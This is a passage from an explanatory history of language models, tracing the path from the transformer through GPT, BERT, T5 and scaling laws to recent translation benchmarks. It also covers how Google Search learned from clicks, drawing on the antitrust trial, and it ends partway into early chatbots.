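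Between 2014 and May 2017, other researchers described attention, dot-product scoring, self-attention, masked decoders that trained in parallel, and position vectors. Google's translation service already used residual connections. The 2017 team added the scaling factor and the multiple heads, and showed that a translator could work without recurrence or convolution. Facebook and DeepMind were also working on fast, parallel translators, so someone else might well have found a similar design within a few years.

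It is hard to say what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. At NVIDIA's panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. He said an industrial revolution powered by steam alone would have been possible, "but it would just have been a pain".

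## From translation model to general language model: GPT, BERT and T5

The 2017 transformer learned from pairs of sentences, with an encoder to read the English and a decoder to write the German or French. Its decoder was already close to a language model, since it predicted each word from the words before it. In January 2018 a team at Google removed the encoder. Five months later OpenAI trained a decoder-only transformer on thousands of books and adapted it to tasks unrelated to translation.

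### Dropping the encoder

Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, trained a network to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title and source documents. Two of the team, Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the transformer. For each of about 1.9 million training articles, the team collected the pages the article cited and the top Google results for its section titles. The search results alone typically came to about 49,000 words per article, so a simple program picked out the paragraphs that best matched the title, and the network read only the start of that selection.

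Even so, the inputs were far longer than a sentence. The standard transformer did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and could not learn the task with 2,000. The team therefore joined the input and output into a single sequence, with a separator between them, and trained a decoder on the whole sequence.

Applied to translation, with a slash for the separator, a training example would read "the black cat / le chat noir". The network learns to predict each item from everything to its left:

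| Text so far | Next item | Does an encoder-decoder also train on this? |
|---|---|---|
| the | black | No |
| the black | cat | No |
| the black cat | / | No |
| the black cat / | le | Yes |
| the black cat / le | chat | Yes |
| the black cat / le chat | noir | Yes |

If $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the joined sequence, its probability is

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} p(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

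This is the formula for an ordinary language model, with the source sentence as the first part of the text so far. To translate, a user supplies the English sentence and the separator, and the model continues with the French. Self-attention lets each French word draw on all the English words, so the model doesn't need a separate attention step between an encoder and a decoder.

Dropping the encoder removes almost half the parameters, but the mask that hides later words then applies to the input too. In the phrase "black cat", a decoder can't use "cat" when it represents "black", as an encoder can.

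The results on Wikipedia articles were as follows. Lower loss is better, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the real article from 0 to 100.

| Model | Input tokens | Loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Decoder only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder only, cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
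| Same, with mixture-of-experts layer | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The plain decoder had a lower loss than the encoder-decoder but a slightly lower ROUGE-L score, even with eight times as much input. Its main advantage was that it could handle this longer input, and a form of attention that needed less computation then let it handle even more. Some layers attended only within blocks of 256 tokens, and others merged every three neighboring keys and values into one. The LSTM's score is weak evidence about LSTMs in general, because this one had only two layers of 128 units.

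Liu and colleagues still trained on pairs of sources and articles. But a network that treats input and output as one sequence can learn from any text, paired or not.

### Pretraining before GPT

For years, researchers had been looking for ways to use unpaired text. A program that started with word2vec's vectors could learn a task from fewer labeled examples, but "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

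In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pretrained a whole LSTM in two ways. They trained it either to predict the next word of a text or to read a text and then reproduce it. The second method used essentially the same design as the translator Le had built with Sutskever a year earlier, but with English as both input and output. They then trained the network further to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. Without pretraining, it misclassified 13.5% of reviews. Next-word prediction reduced that to 7.6%, and copying reduced it to 7.2%.

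Two projects in early 2018 took this further, still using LSTMs. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, ran one language model forwards through a sentence and another backwards, and used their internal states as word vectors, so "bank" had a different vector in each sentence. However, each task still needed its own network to use the vectors. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, pretrained a language model on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it, which means continuing to train the same model on labeled examples of the task. On one task, fine-tuning on 100 labeled examples worked as well as training from scratch on 100 times as many.

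### GPT-1

OpenAI combined this recipe with the decoder in the model now known as GPT-1, released in June 2018. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes the model. It cites Google's Wikipedia project for the decoder and identifies Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest to its own.

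Pretraining maximized the usual sum,

$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

where $u_i$ is a token and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, up to 512 here. The network had 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each, and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer holds about 7.1 million parameters, so the layers account for 85 million, and the vectors for some 40,000 tokens bring the total to about 117 million. The tokens came from byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and colleagues had introduced for translation.

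Radford and colleagues trained the model on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, including many romance, fantasy and adventure titles. They wanted long unbroken passages so that the model could learn connections across many sentences. ELMo had used a collection of about the same size, but with its sentences shuffled. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs, according to OpenAI's announcement.

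Fine-tuning needed hardly any new parts. To decide whether "Bob is awake" follows from "Bob cannot sleep", the program joined the two sentences with a delimiter and ran them through the model. It multiplied the vector at the last token by one new table of weights, and a softmax turned the result into probabilities for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". For a multiple-choice question, it ran the passage and question once with each answer and compared the scores. During fine-tuning, the program also continued to train the model on next-word prediction, at half weight. Three passes through the labeled examples were usually enough.

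Radford and colleagues got the best results so far on nine of 12 tasks. These are some of their scores:

| Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| Reading questions from school exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (large mixed set) | 80.6 | 82.1 |
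| Does one sentence follow from another? (2,490 examples) | 61.7 | 56.0 |

Several of the systems it beat were groups of networks designed for one task. The last row shows that fine-tuning could still fail when labeled examples were few.

The team also tested how much the transformer and pretraining each contributed. Both helped, but pretraining helped considerably more. The full model averaged 74.7 across the tasks, compared with 69.1 for an LSTM with the same pretraining and 59.9 for the transformer without pretraining.

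### BERT and both sides of a word

In the sentence "The bank was steep, so we dragged the canoe up slowly," a reader can tell from "steep" and "canoe" that "bank" means a riverbank. GPT-1 can't use later words when it represents "bank", so its only context is "The".

A network learning to predict the next word can't be given the text that follows, because that text includes the answer. In October 2018 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google got around this by hiding words and training the network to predict them from the text on both sides. Their model, BERT, is a transformer encoder with no decoder. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage and measures the loss only on those. It replaces most of them with a blank, so the network might be given "The ___ was steep, so we dragged the canoe up slowly" and have to assign "bank" a high probability.

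Text in actual use has no blanks, so a network that had learned to pay attention only to blanks would do badly on it. The training program therefore blanks out 80% of the chosen tokens, swaps 10% for random words and leaves 10% unchanged. Any ordinary-looking word may then be one the network is tested on, so it has to keep a good representation of every word. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. Researchers at Facebook later found that they could drop this task without hurting performance.

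Devlin's team made the smaller BERT about the same size as GPT-1, with 110 million parameters, so that the two could be compared. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters and trained for four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. The training text was BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the larger BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

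BERT was trained on more text than GPT-1 and with a different objective, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of looking both ways. Devlin's team isolated it in another experiment. They trained two versions of the smaller model on the same data, both without the passage-order exercise, and tested how well each could find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. The left-to-right version scored 77.8 and the one that filled in blanks scored 87.9.

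With this method, though, BERT learns from only about 77 predictions per 512-token passage, compared with about 512 for GPT-1. A network that fills gaps in finished text is also poor at writing new text, because the later words don't exist yet. BERT is better suited to sorting, comparing and finding text, so Google soon used it in Search.

### T5 and the return of the encoder

In October 2019 Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a third design, T5 ("Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer"), which kept both the encoder and the decoder of the original translation model. T5 treats every task like translation, taking text as input and producing text as output. Each input starts with a short label such as "translate English to German:" or "summarize:". To judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the model writes "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and to rate how similar two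 sentences are, it writes a number such as "3.8". All tasks use the same network, loss and method of generating answers, so T5 doesn't need the new output layer that GPT-1 and BERT added for each task.

In pretraining, T5 learned to fill in short runs of words removed from a passage. The encoder might read "the keys that (gap 1) left in the (gap 2) are missing", and the decoder would have to produce "(gap 1) the caretaker (gap 2) kitchen". The training text was about 750 GB of cleaned-up English web pages. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, set new records on 18 of 24 tests.

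None of the 18 was a translation test. Though it was a general model, T5 came close to the previous best on English to French, scoring 43.4 BLEU against 43.8. It fell further short on English to German (32.1 against 33.8) and English to Romanian (28.1 against 38.5). Raffel's team thought the English-only pretraining was probably to blame, and the best translation systems also used a lot of extra foreign-language text.

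Raffel and colleagues also compared designs directly, with the same gap-filling exercise and about the same amount of computation:

| Design | GLUE | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 83.3 | 39.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, both halves sharing weights | 82.8 | 39.0 |
| Decoder that can look both ways within its input | 81.8 | 38.0 |
| Decoder only, strictly left to right | 74.7 | 35.3 |

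The strict decoder performed worst. Most of its disadvantage disappeared when the mask no longer applied to the input and each word could draw on the words after it, so the problem was mainly the left-to-right reading rather than the lack of an encoder. Today's chatbots still use the strict decoder, a choice that must rest on something other than accuracy after fine-tuning.

Decoder-only models were convenient at scale. Every token in a passage is a training example, and the model uses the same operation to process a question, generate an answer and process the next question. This suits open-ended writing and conversation, where each output becomes part of the next input, while an encoder-decoder suits tasks with a distinct input and output, such as translation or summarization. Decoder-only models also turned out to need less fine-tuning, or none.

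### Translation without translation training

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from about eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues used Reddit votes as a quality filter, taking only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points.

They argued that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks. A web page might quote a French phrase and then explain it in English. A model will predict the explanation better if it can translate, so with enough text and parameters it should pick up some of that ability without anyone labeling the page as translation data.

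To test this, they gave GPT-2 several lines of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. The model's translations scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. The 2017 transformer had scored 41.8 on the same test. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5. But the team had deliberately filtered out non-English pages, and afterwards found only about 10 MB of French in the training text, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects on translation without paired sentences had used. With so little French to learn from, it is surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all.

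GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. About 93% of the words were English, but this time the team kept the text in other languages. The next table compares its BLEU scores with zero, one and 64 examples in the prompt to the best scores the team could find for systems trained on translated sentence pairs.

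| Direction | No examples | 1 example | 64 examples | Best trained translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

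GPT-3's parameters are the same in all three columns. The examples are part of the text it continues, an approach called few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues suspected that few researchers had been competing on French to English and German to English, the two pairs where GPT-3 won, so the real state of the art was probably higher.

The gap between directions is more telling: GPT-3 was 11 to 18 points behind when translating out of English but roughly level when translating into it. It had a very good model of English and a much weaker one of Romanian. IBM's 1990 translator had a similar bias toward English, because its language model learned from English text alone.

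### The scaling laws

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI had some grounds for expecting this to pay off. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues there published measurements from many language models of different sizes. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models grew, provided the models had enough data and trained for long enough:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

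Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of $(58{,}667)^{0.076}$, or about 2.30, and for one with 175 billion it gives about 1.60. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would double, from $e^{-2.30}$, or 10%, to $e^{-1.60}$, or 20%.

That is a small improvement for 117 times as many parameters, since each tenfold increase reduces the loss by only 16%. But the improvement was predictable and showed no sign of stopping, which made larger models attractive. Kaplan's team had tested models only up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so the second figure is an extrapolation, but Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the predicted trend as they increased computation by another factor of 100.

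Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amounts of text and computation. They also trained LSTMs, which did about as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but then fell behind because they made less use of the earlier text. The shape of the network otherwise mattered little.

Researchers at Baidu had already reported smooth curves of this kind in 2017, for translation, speech recognition and images as well as language modelling. Kaplan's team at OpenAI turned them into advice on how to use extra computation, recommending that most of it go into bigger models. That advice was partly wrong. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model, when its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed one four times as large that had trained on much less text. The formulas also predict only the loss, so nobody could have used them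 to predict that GPT-3 would translate from Romanian.

### Why OpenAI chose text prediction

Google could justify work on better language models by pointing to Translate and Search, but OpenAI had no such products. When it launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Radford and colleagues developed GPT because labeled examples are scarce for most language tasks, while raw text is plentiful. They were more ambitious in the GPT-2 paper, where they criticized the field for producing narrow experts, each trained on its own dataset, and proposed working towards a general system that wouldn't need a new dataset for each task.

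An earlier experiment had encouraged them. In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although they hadn't trained it to classify sentiment, one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was favorable, apparently because this helped predict the text that followed. A simple classifier built on the network beat the previous record on a standard test of sentiment.

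Those reviews came from a dataset that Julian McAuley and colleagues had assembled for research on product recommendation. OpenAI used the text but none of the recommendation methods, so this link between recommendation research and the GPT models is only through data.

Sutskever is a more direct link to translation. He co-authored Google's 2014 translator, co-founded OpenAI, and co-authored both the review experiment and GPT-1. In a 2023 interview on the *Eye on AI* podcast, he recalled that OpenAI had been exploring prediction with recurrent networks, whose memory was too limited, and that he saw almost immediately that the transformer solved this. The same year, he told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it.

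Both interviews took place after ChatGPT had made the decision look brilliant. In 2018 OpenAI was also working hard on a system that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could manipulate a cube, so it was not relying on text alone. But the 2017 experiment shows that the interest in prediction came before the transformer, which supports Sutskever's account.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

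General language models have since overtaken most dedicated translators. The best evidence comes from WMT, the annual translation contest that supplied the test sets for Google's 2014 translator and the transformer. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", where LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation. Human translations were in the top group for seven of the 11 language pairs that year.

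Human translators were in the top group for six of 15 language pairs in 2025, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organizers had picked unusually difficult texts, and professional annotators marked the errors. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other system in 14 language pairs. The human translators were still far ahead in some languages, such as Icelandic, where their translations from English scored 20 points higher than Gemini's.

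The organizers also collected output from three public translation services, whose names they withheld. One service placed third or fourth on English to Serbian, the best result of the three. The other two have no placing, apparently because automatic scoring screened them out before the annotators began. One of the organizers, Dranch (2025), concluded in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task. The brand names are Dranch's own interpretation, and the Serbian result shows that at least one service could outperform many language models.

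Dedicated translation systems have also become harder to define. All but one of the outside teams in 2025 used language models, and most fine-tuned a model that someone else had pretrained. One such system, Algharb, started from a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters and came first in English-to-Chinese translation. So special training for translation still helps, but it now starts from a general model.

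Automatic scores call for caution because human judgments can differ from them. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one language pair in 2025, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators placed it considerably lower. The following 2026 figures come from AI judges and cover 20 language pairs from the WMT26 test. Tencent published them in *Hy-MT3* (2026), which introduces its latest translation model. TransRubric is Tencent's own scoring method and uses DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges. GEMBA is an older method, used here with an OpenAI model as judge.

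| System | Type | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General, with reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General, with reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | General, with reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | General, with reasoning | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Language model tuned for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | Language model tuned for translation | 81.7 | 81.5 |
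| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | Commercial service | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Volcano Translator | Commercial service | 51.5 | 51.8 |

DeepSeek's model is both the top-scoring model and one of the TransRubric judges. Its lead over Hy-MT3 shrinks from seven points to about two when OpenAI's model is the judge. On the OpenAI model's scores, the tuned models are level with most of the general ones. Hy-MT3 uses only three billion parameters per token and doesn't write out any reasoning before translating. The three commercial services are at least 14 points behind Hy-MT3 whichever judge is used.

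Translating with a model that reasons before it answers is expensive. In the 2025 contest, translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini, which reasoned first, compared with $32 with GPT-4.1. A firm that translates millions of pages has good reason to prefer a small tuned model.

Many teams also run a language model several times on the same text. Kocmi and colleagues report that 16 entries in 2025 had a language model correct a draft or reason about the translation. Eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the program generates many candidates and picks the one most similar to the others.

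*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes Cohere's 2026 entry, lists among its authors Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer, and Phil Blunsom, who was working on neural translation in 2013. It describes WMT24++, an older and widely used test, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and WMT26 as much harder.

People still seem to improve on machine translation. In an unofficial automatic ranking from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), translations that people had post-edited, which normally means correcting a machine's draft, had the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind systems such as GPT 5.5. The ranking may partly reflect the automatic scorer's bias toward machine-like prose, and the ranking's designers accept that only human judges can settle the matter.

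The oldest method, translating with dictionaries and rules, hasn't quite disappeared either. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference program, lists an entry by Flammie Pirinen, who used this method to build a translator for Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia with few speakers and little text online.

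## Google Search: learning from clicks and learning from text

Neural networks replaced Google's phrase-based translator within a few years. Search changed more slowly, partly because it already had an effective way to learn from its users. Many details of how it did so became public through *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states in 2020. The plaintiffs argued that Google's huge supply of user data made it hard for rivals to compete, so lawyers questioned engineers for days about the data's value to search.

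### How Search used clicks

The central problem in search is deciding whether a page is relevant to a query. Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google for about 17 years, testified that a person can decide this by reading the page, but that computers "couldn't read". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Google got around this by showing pages to people and recording their reactions. If many people who search for "cat" click on pages about kittens, a program can learn that the two words are related without knowing what either means.

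The simplest of these systems is NavBoost, which dates from about 2005. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of Search, described it in the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). NavBoost stores the clicks that each page received for each query over the past 13 months, with separate records for different places and for phones and desktop computers. For example, phone users who type "Norton pub" probably want a pub, while desktop users more often mean a publisher. Google uses NavBoost and many other signals to reduce tens of thousands of matching pages to a few hundred.

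NavBoost has a lot of click data for common queries but none for a query that nobody has typed. Google's 2007 language model, which stored a separate count for each exact sequence of words, had much the same weakness. In the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Lehman called NavBoost a "memorization" system. Over the previous 10 to 15 years, Google had put its main effort into "generalization" systems, which look for patterns in clicks and apply them to new cases.

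Lehman also explained why extra data helps NavBoost less and less. The chance that Google has seen a query before grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of past queries. Suppose Google has seen half of today's queries before after collecting 10 billion searches, and 60% after collecting 100 billion. It would then need a trillion to reach 70%. (These figures are invented.)

### Scoring a model that predicts clicks

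Several teams at Google had built their own systems for learning from clicks. Lehman (2016) argued in *Unified Click Prediction* that they were all working on the same problem of predicting what users would click if they had a fair chance to. Search collected about a billion new examples of user behavior every day, so engineers could train a model on past clicks and test it on later ones.

Suppose two models learn from clicks up to Sunday. On Monday, a user sees two results and clicks only the first. The table scores the models with the cross-entropy loss, using invented probabilities:

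| Model | Predicted chance of a click on the first result | On the second result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 0.20 | −ln 0.30 − ln 0.80 = 1.43 |
| New | 0.40 | 0.10 | −ln 0.40 − ln 0.90 = 1.02 |

The new model does better here, and with a billion examples a day engineers can detect much smaller differences. A model gains little by memorizing its training examples, because it is tested on later clicks and has to handle new queries and pages. Lehman called this "a fully-quantifiable objective", unlike the larger problem of making search results good.

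The alternative was to learn from paid raters, who judge how well results match a query. Google had about a million of these ratings and roughly 100 billion clicks. Lehman gave an example in which clicks showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries that start with "dr". A set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million.

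A perfect click predictor would have to imitate a human searcher. Lehman said this reminded him of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Sutskever later made a similar argument about next-word prediction. But Lehman thought the task was too large for any machine-learning system in 2016.

People tend to click whatever is at the top, so clicks have to be corrected for a result's position. An early Google signal divided a link's clicks by the number of times Google had shown it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a call from a later stage of the case, explains that this signal would have kept the top results on top. Suppose the first result gets 30 clicks in 100 showings and the second gets 20. If pages in those positions usually get 30 and 10, the second page is doing unusually well. A Google engineer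 developed a version of the signal that takes position into account.

Ranking pages by predicted clicks can promote the wrong ones even when the predictions are accurate. Lehman warned that ranking by clicks alone would favor clickbait and push down official pages, and said of click prediction, "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." In the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), Nayak said that small improvements in page quality tended to reduce clicks in live tests. Google therefore judged its results mainly by a score from 0 to 100 based on ratings from about 16,000 people. Removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

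So Google used clicks mostly to train its systems and ratings mostly to evaluate them. YouTube's engineers had dealt with the same problem by predicting watch time, which they could measure without raters.

### RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank

Google began using deep learning to rank web pages in 2015. Nayak testified that its three main deep-learning models for ranking all trained partly on clicks and queries:

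| System | What it does with a query | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| NavBoost (not deep learning) | Looks up past clicks on each page for that query | 13 months of clicks |
| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages | Queries and clicks, at first from 13 months, then human ratings |
| RankEmbed BERT | Compares a vector for the query with a vector for each page | A small share of queries and clicks, then human ratings |
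| DeepRank | Uses BERT to read the text and adjust the ranking | Raw text, through BERT, then user data |

RankBrain is an ordinary feed-forward network. It took too much computation to run on hundreds of pages, so Google ran it only on the best candidates. Google could not have trained it on human ratings alone, and had to keep retraining it on new data so that it would reflect recent events.

RankEmbed, which originally did not use BERT, works much like the network that picked YouTube's candidate videos, with a query in place of the user and pages in place of videos. It is fast enough to find a few relevant pages that the ordinary index lookup missed. According to the notes from the call with Nayak, Google trained RankEmbed on a sample of one month's searches. It does well on common queries but can do badly on rare ones.

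DeepRank, the newest of the three, is what Google calls BERT when using it to rank pages. Because it is a transformer, it costs more to train than RankBrain. According to a 2019 presentation that lawyers showed Nayak in court, DeepRank provided language understanding and common sense, and RankBrain identified what users wanted from unusual queries. By 2023, Nayak said, DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's role.

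Google did not hand ranking over to these models entirely. Nayak thought doing so would make the results very hard to control. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) reports that engineers still designed almost every other signal by hand, so they would know what to fix when something broke. They also tried to split DeepRank's output into parts they could understand.

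### Lehman's email about BERT

Google first used BERT, which learns language by filling in hidden words, for a smaller task than web ranking. The WebAnswers team was responsible for the short answers that sometimes appear above the search results, and in late 2018 BERT beat all of the team's existing systems combined by a large margin. Lehman told the court that this made about a decade of work by dozens of engineers irrelevant.

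In an email to Search leaders on December 26, 2018, Lehman predicted that a deep-learning system would soon outperform the methods Google had spent 20 years developing to judge relevance. He was nearly certain this would happen within five years and thought it could take as little as six months. *Thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2019) contains the email and replies from two colleagues.

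Lehman worried that another company might build such a system first, as had nearly happened in translation. Deep learning had "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. Google did well afterwards because it had invested heavily in deep learning, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks. Search looked vulnerable in the same way because of what Lehman called a "startling conclusion" from BERT, that huge amounts of user feedback could be "largely replaced by unsupervised learning from raw text". Any large company can collect text from the web without the billions of clicks that only a popular search engine gets.

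He also said Search might hold out longer because it relied on memorization systems "much larger than any current ML model", which held much knowledge about language and the world. He expected them to lose this advantage eventually. But he advised against moving everything to deep learning at once, because Google might give up years of ordinary improvements while it waited.

BERT had beaten a decade of engineering at WebAnswers, but this was weaker evidence about clicks than the email suggests, because WebAnswers didn't depend on them. People have little need to click when the answer is already on the screen, and Lehman later testified that he wasn't sure the WebAnswers team used click data at all. After BERT had learned from raw text, the team still needed to fine-tune it on questions and passages that paid raters had marked as good or bad.

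Google's *Bullet-points for presentation to Sundar*, written for chief executive Sundar Pichai, noted that any competitor could use BERT but that "our training data gives us a nice head-start". The government's lawyer suggested that this advantage came from user data, but Lehman replied that the phrase referred to the human-rated answers. His explanation fits WebAnswers, though the same document reports promising early experiments in web ranking, where clicks mattered much more.

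In a reply to Lehman's email, Alexander Grushetsky wrote that he was "pretty sure" that NavBoost, the older method, did more on its own to increase clicks than the rest of ranking combined. Lehman said in court that this was probably true but misleading. NavBoost promotes pages that people clicked in the past, so people are likely to click them again, even when the pages are bad.

### What happened to the forecast

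The strongest support for Lehman's view came in 2021 with MUM, a much larger version of T5. It learned from web text, without clicks or search queries, and used about a thousand times as much computation as BERT for the same amount of text. Lehman told the judge he had thought machines would need to learn what text meant from how people interacted with it, "but it turned out not to be the case."

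But MUM did not replace the systems built on clicks. Google was still using NavBoost when it launched MUM, and Nayak wrote in 2021 that such models did not make existing systems obsolete. He still believed this in October 2023, almost five years after Lehman's email. He also confirmed a statement in an internal document that BERT did not take over the work of the big memorization systems. According to another document, DeepRank could learn enough language and common sense to guess at relevance, but not nearly enough about the world to capture everything users preferred.

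Newer models needed less click data. RankBrain started with 13 months of it, while later models used 90 days, 60 days or less, according to the notes of the 2025 call with Nayak. But clicks were still one of three fundamental signals of relevance, along with links and the words on the page, according to the call with Kim a few weeks later.

Both engineers had reasons to play down clicks in court. Nayak worked for Google. The government called Lehman as a witness, but Google's lawyer represented him and he was married to a YouTube employee. Lehman's 2018 email is better evidence of what he thought, because he wrote it almost two years before the lawsuit.

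When Judge Amit Mehta asked Lehman to look five or ten years ahead, Lehman expected user data to have a "much diminished" role but thought it would still be useful for measuring popularity. A model can identify a page about toothpaste from its text, but it may need user data to identify which toothpaste most people want. Measuring popularity would take far less data than training a program to interpret words.

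### What the court made of click data

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that user data was important at every stage of producing search results, and that 13 months of Google's data was equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. He also found that generative AI had not yet removed or substantially reduced the need for such data. These findings show that raw text had not replaced clicks by the time of the trial, but they don't contradict Lehman's forecast, which was about the following decade.

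In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including user data used in RankEmbed and Glue, an extension of NavBoost that covers the other features on a results page. Mehta noted that RankEmbed was trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, yet gave better results. Even a modest amount of click data would therefore be useful to a rival.

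Google's engineers had by then given another reason why the data was valuable. Kim said that competitors could use it to reverse-engineer Google's ranking signals. Nayak thought that a few hundred queries and their results would be enough to approximate some of those signals. A rival doing this would be copying Google's judgment about pages, whereas NavBoost uses the data to learn from users' reactions.

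Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn part of the remedies. Google asked the court in October to throw out the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Throwing it out would also remove the legal basis for making Google share click data. They jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

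## Chatbots: Google's unreleased systems and OpenAI's ChatGPT

A network that can learn to translate English sentences into French can also learn to reply to messages, with the message in place of the source sentence and the reply in place of the translation. Google's researchers tried this in 2015 and had a fairly capable chatbot by 2020, but the company didn't offer one to the general public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

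### A reply as a translation

Researchers treated replying to a message as a form of translation before neural translation existed. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) traces the idea to Alan Ritter and colleagues, who used statistical translation methods to generate replies in 2011. Later groups used neural networks to re-rank such replies, and by 2015 several had dropped the phrase tables used in statistical translation.

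Vinyals and Le, who had built Google's 2014 translator with Ilya Sutskever, reused its LSTM design for a chatbot in *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015). They trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk (30 million tokens) and another on film subtitles (923 million tokens). The subtitles didn't show who was speaking, so the program treated every line as a reply to the one before, even when the same character spoke both.

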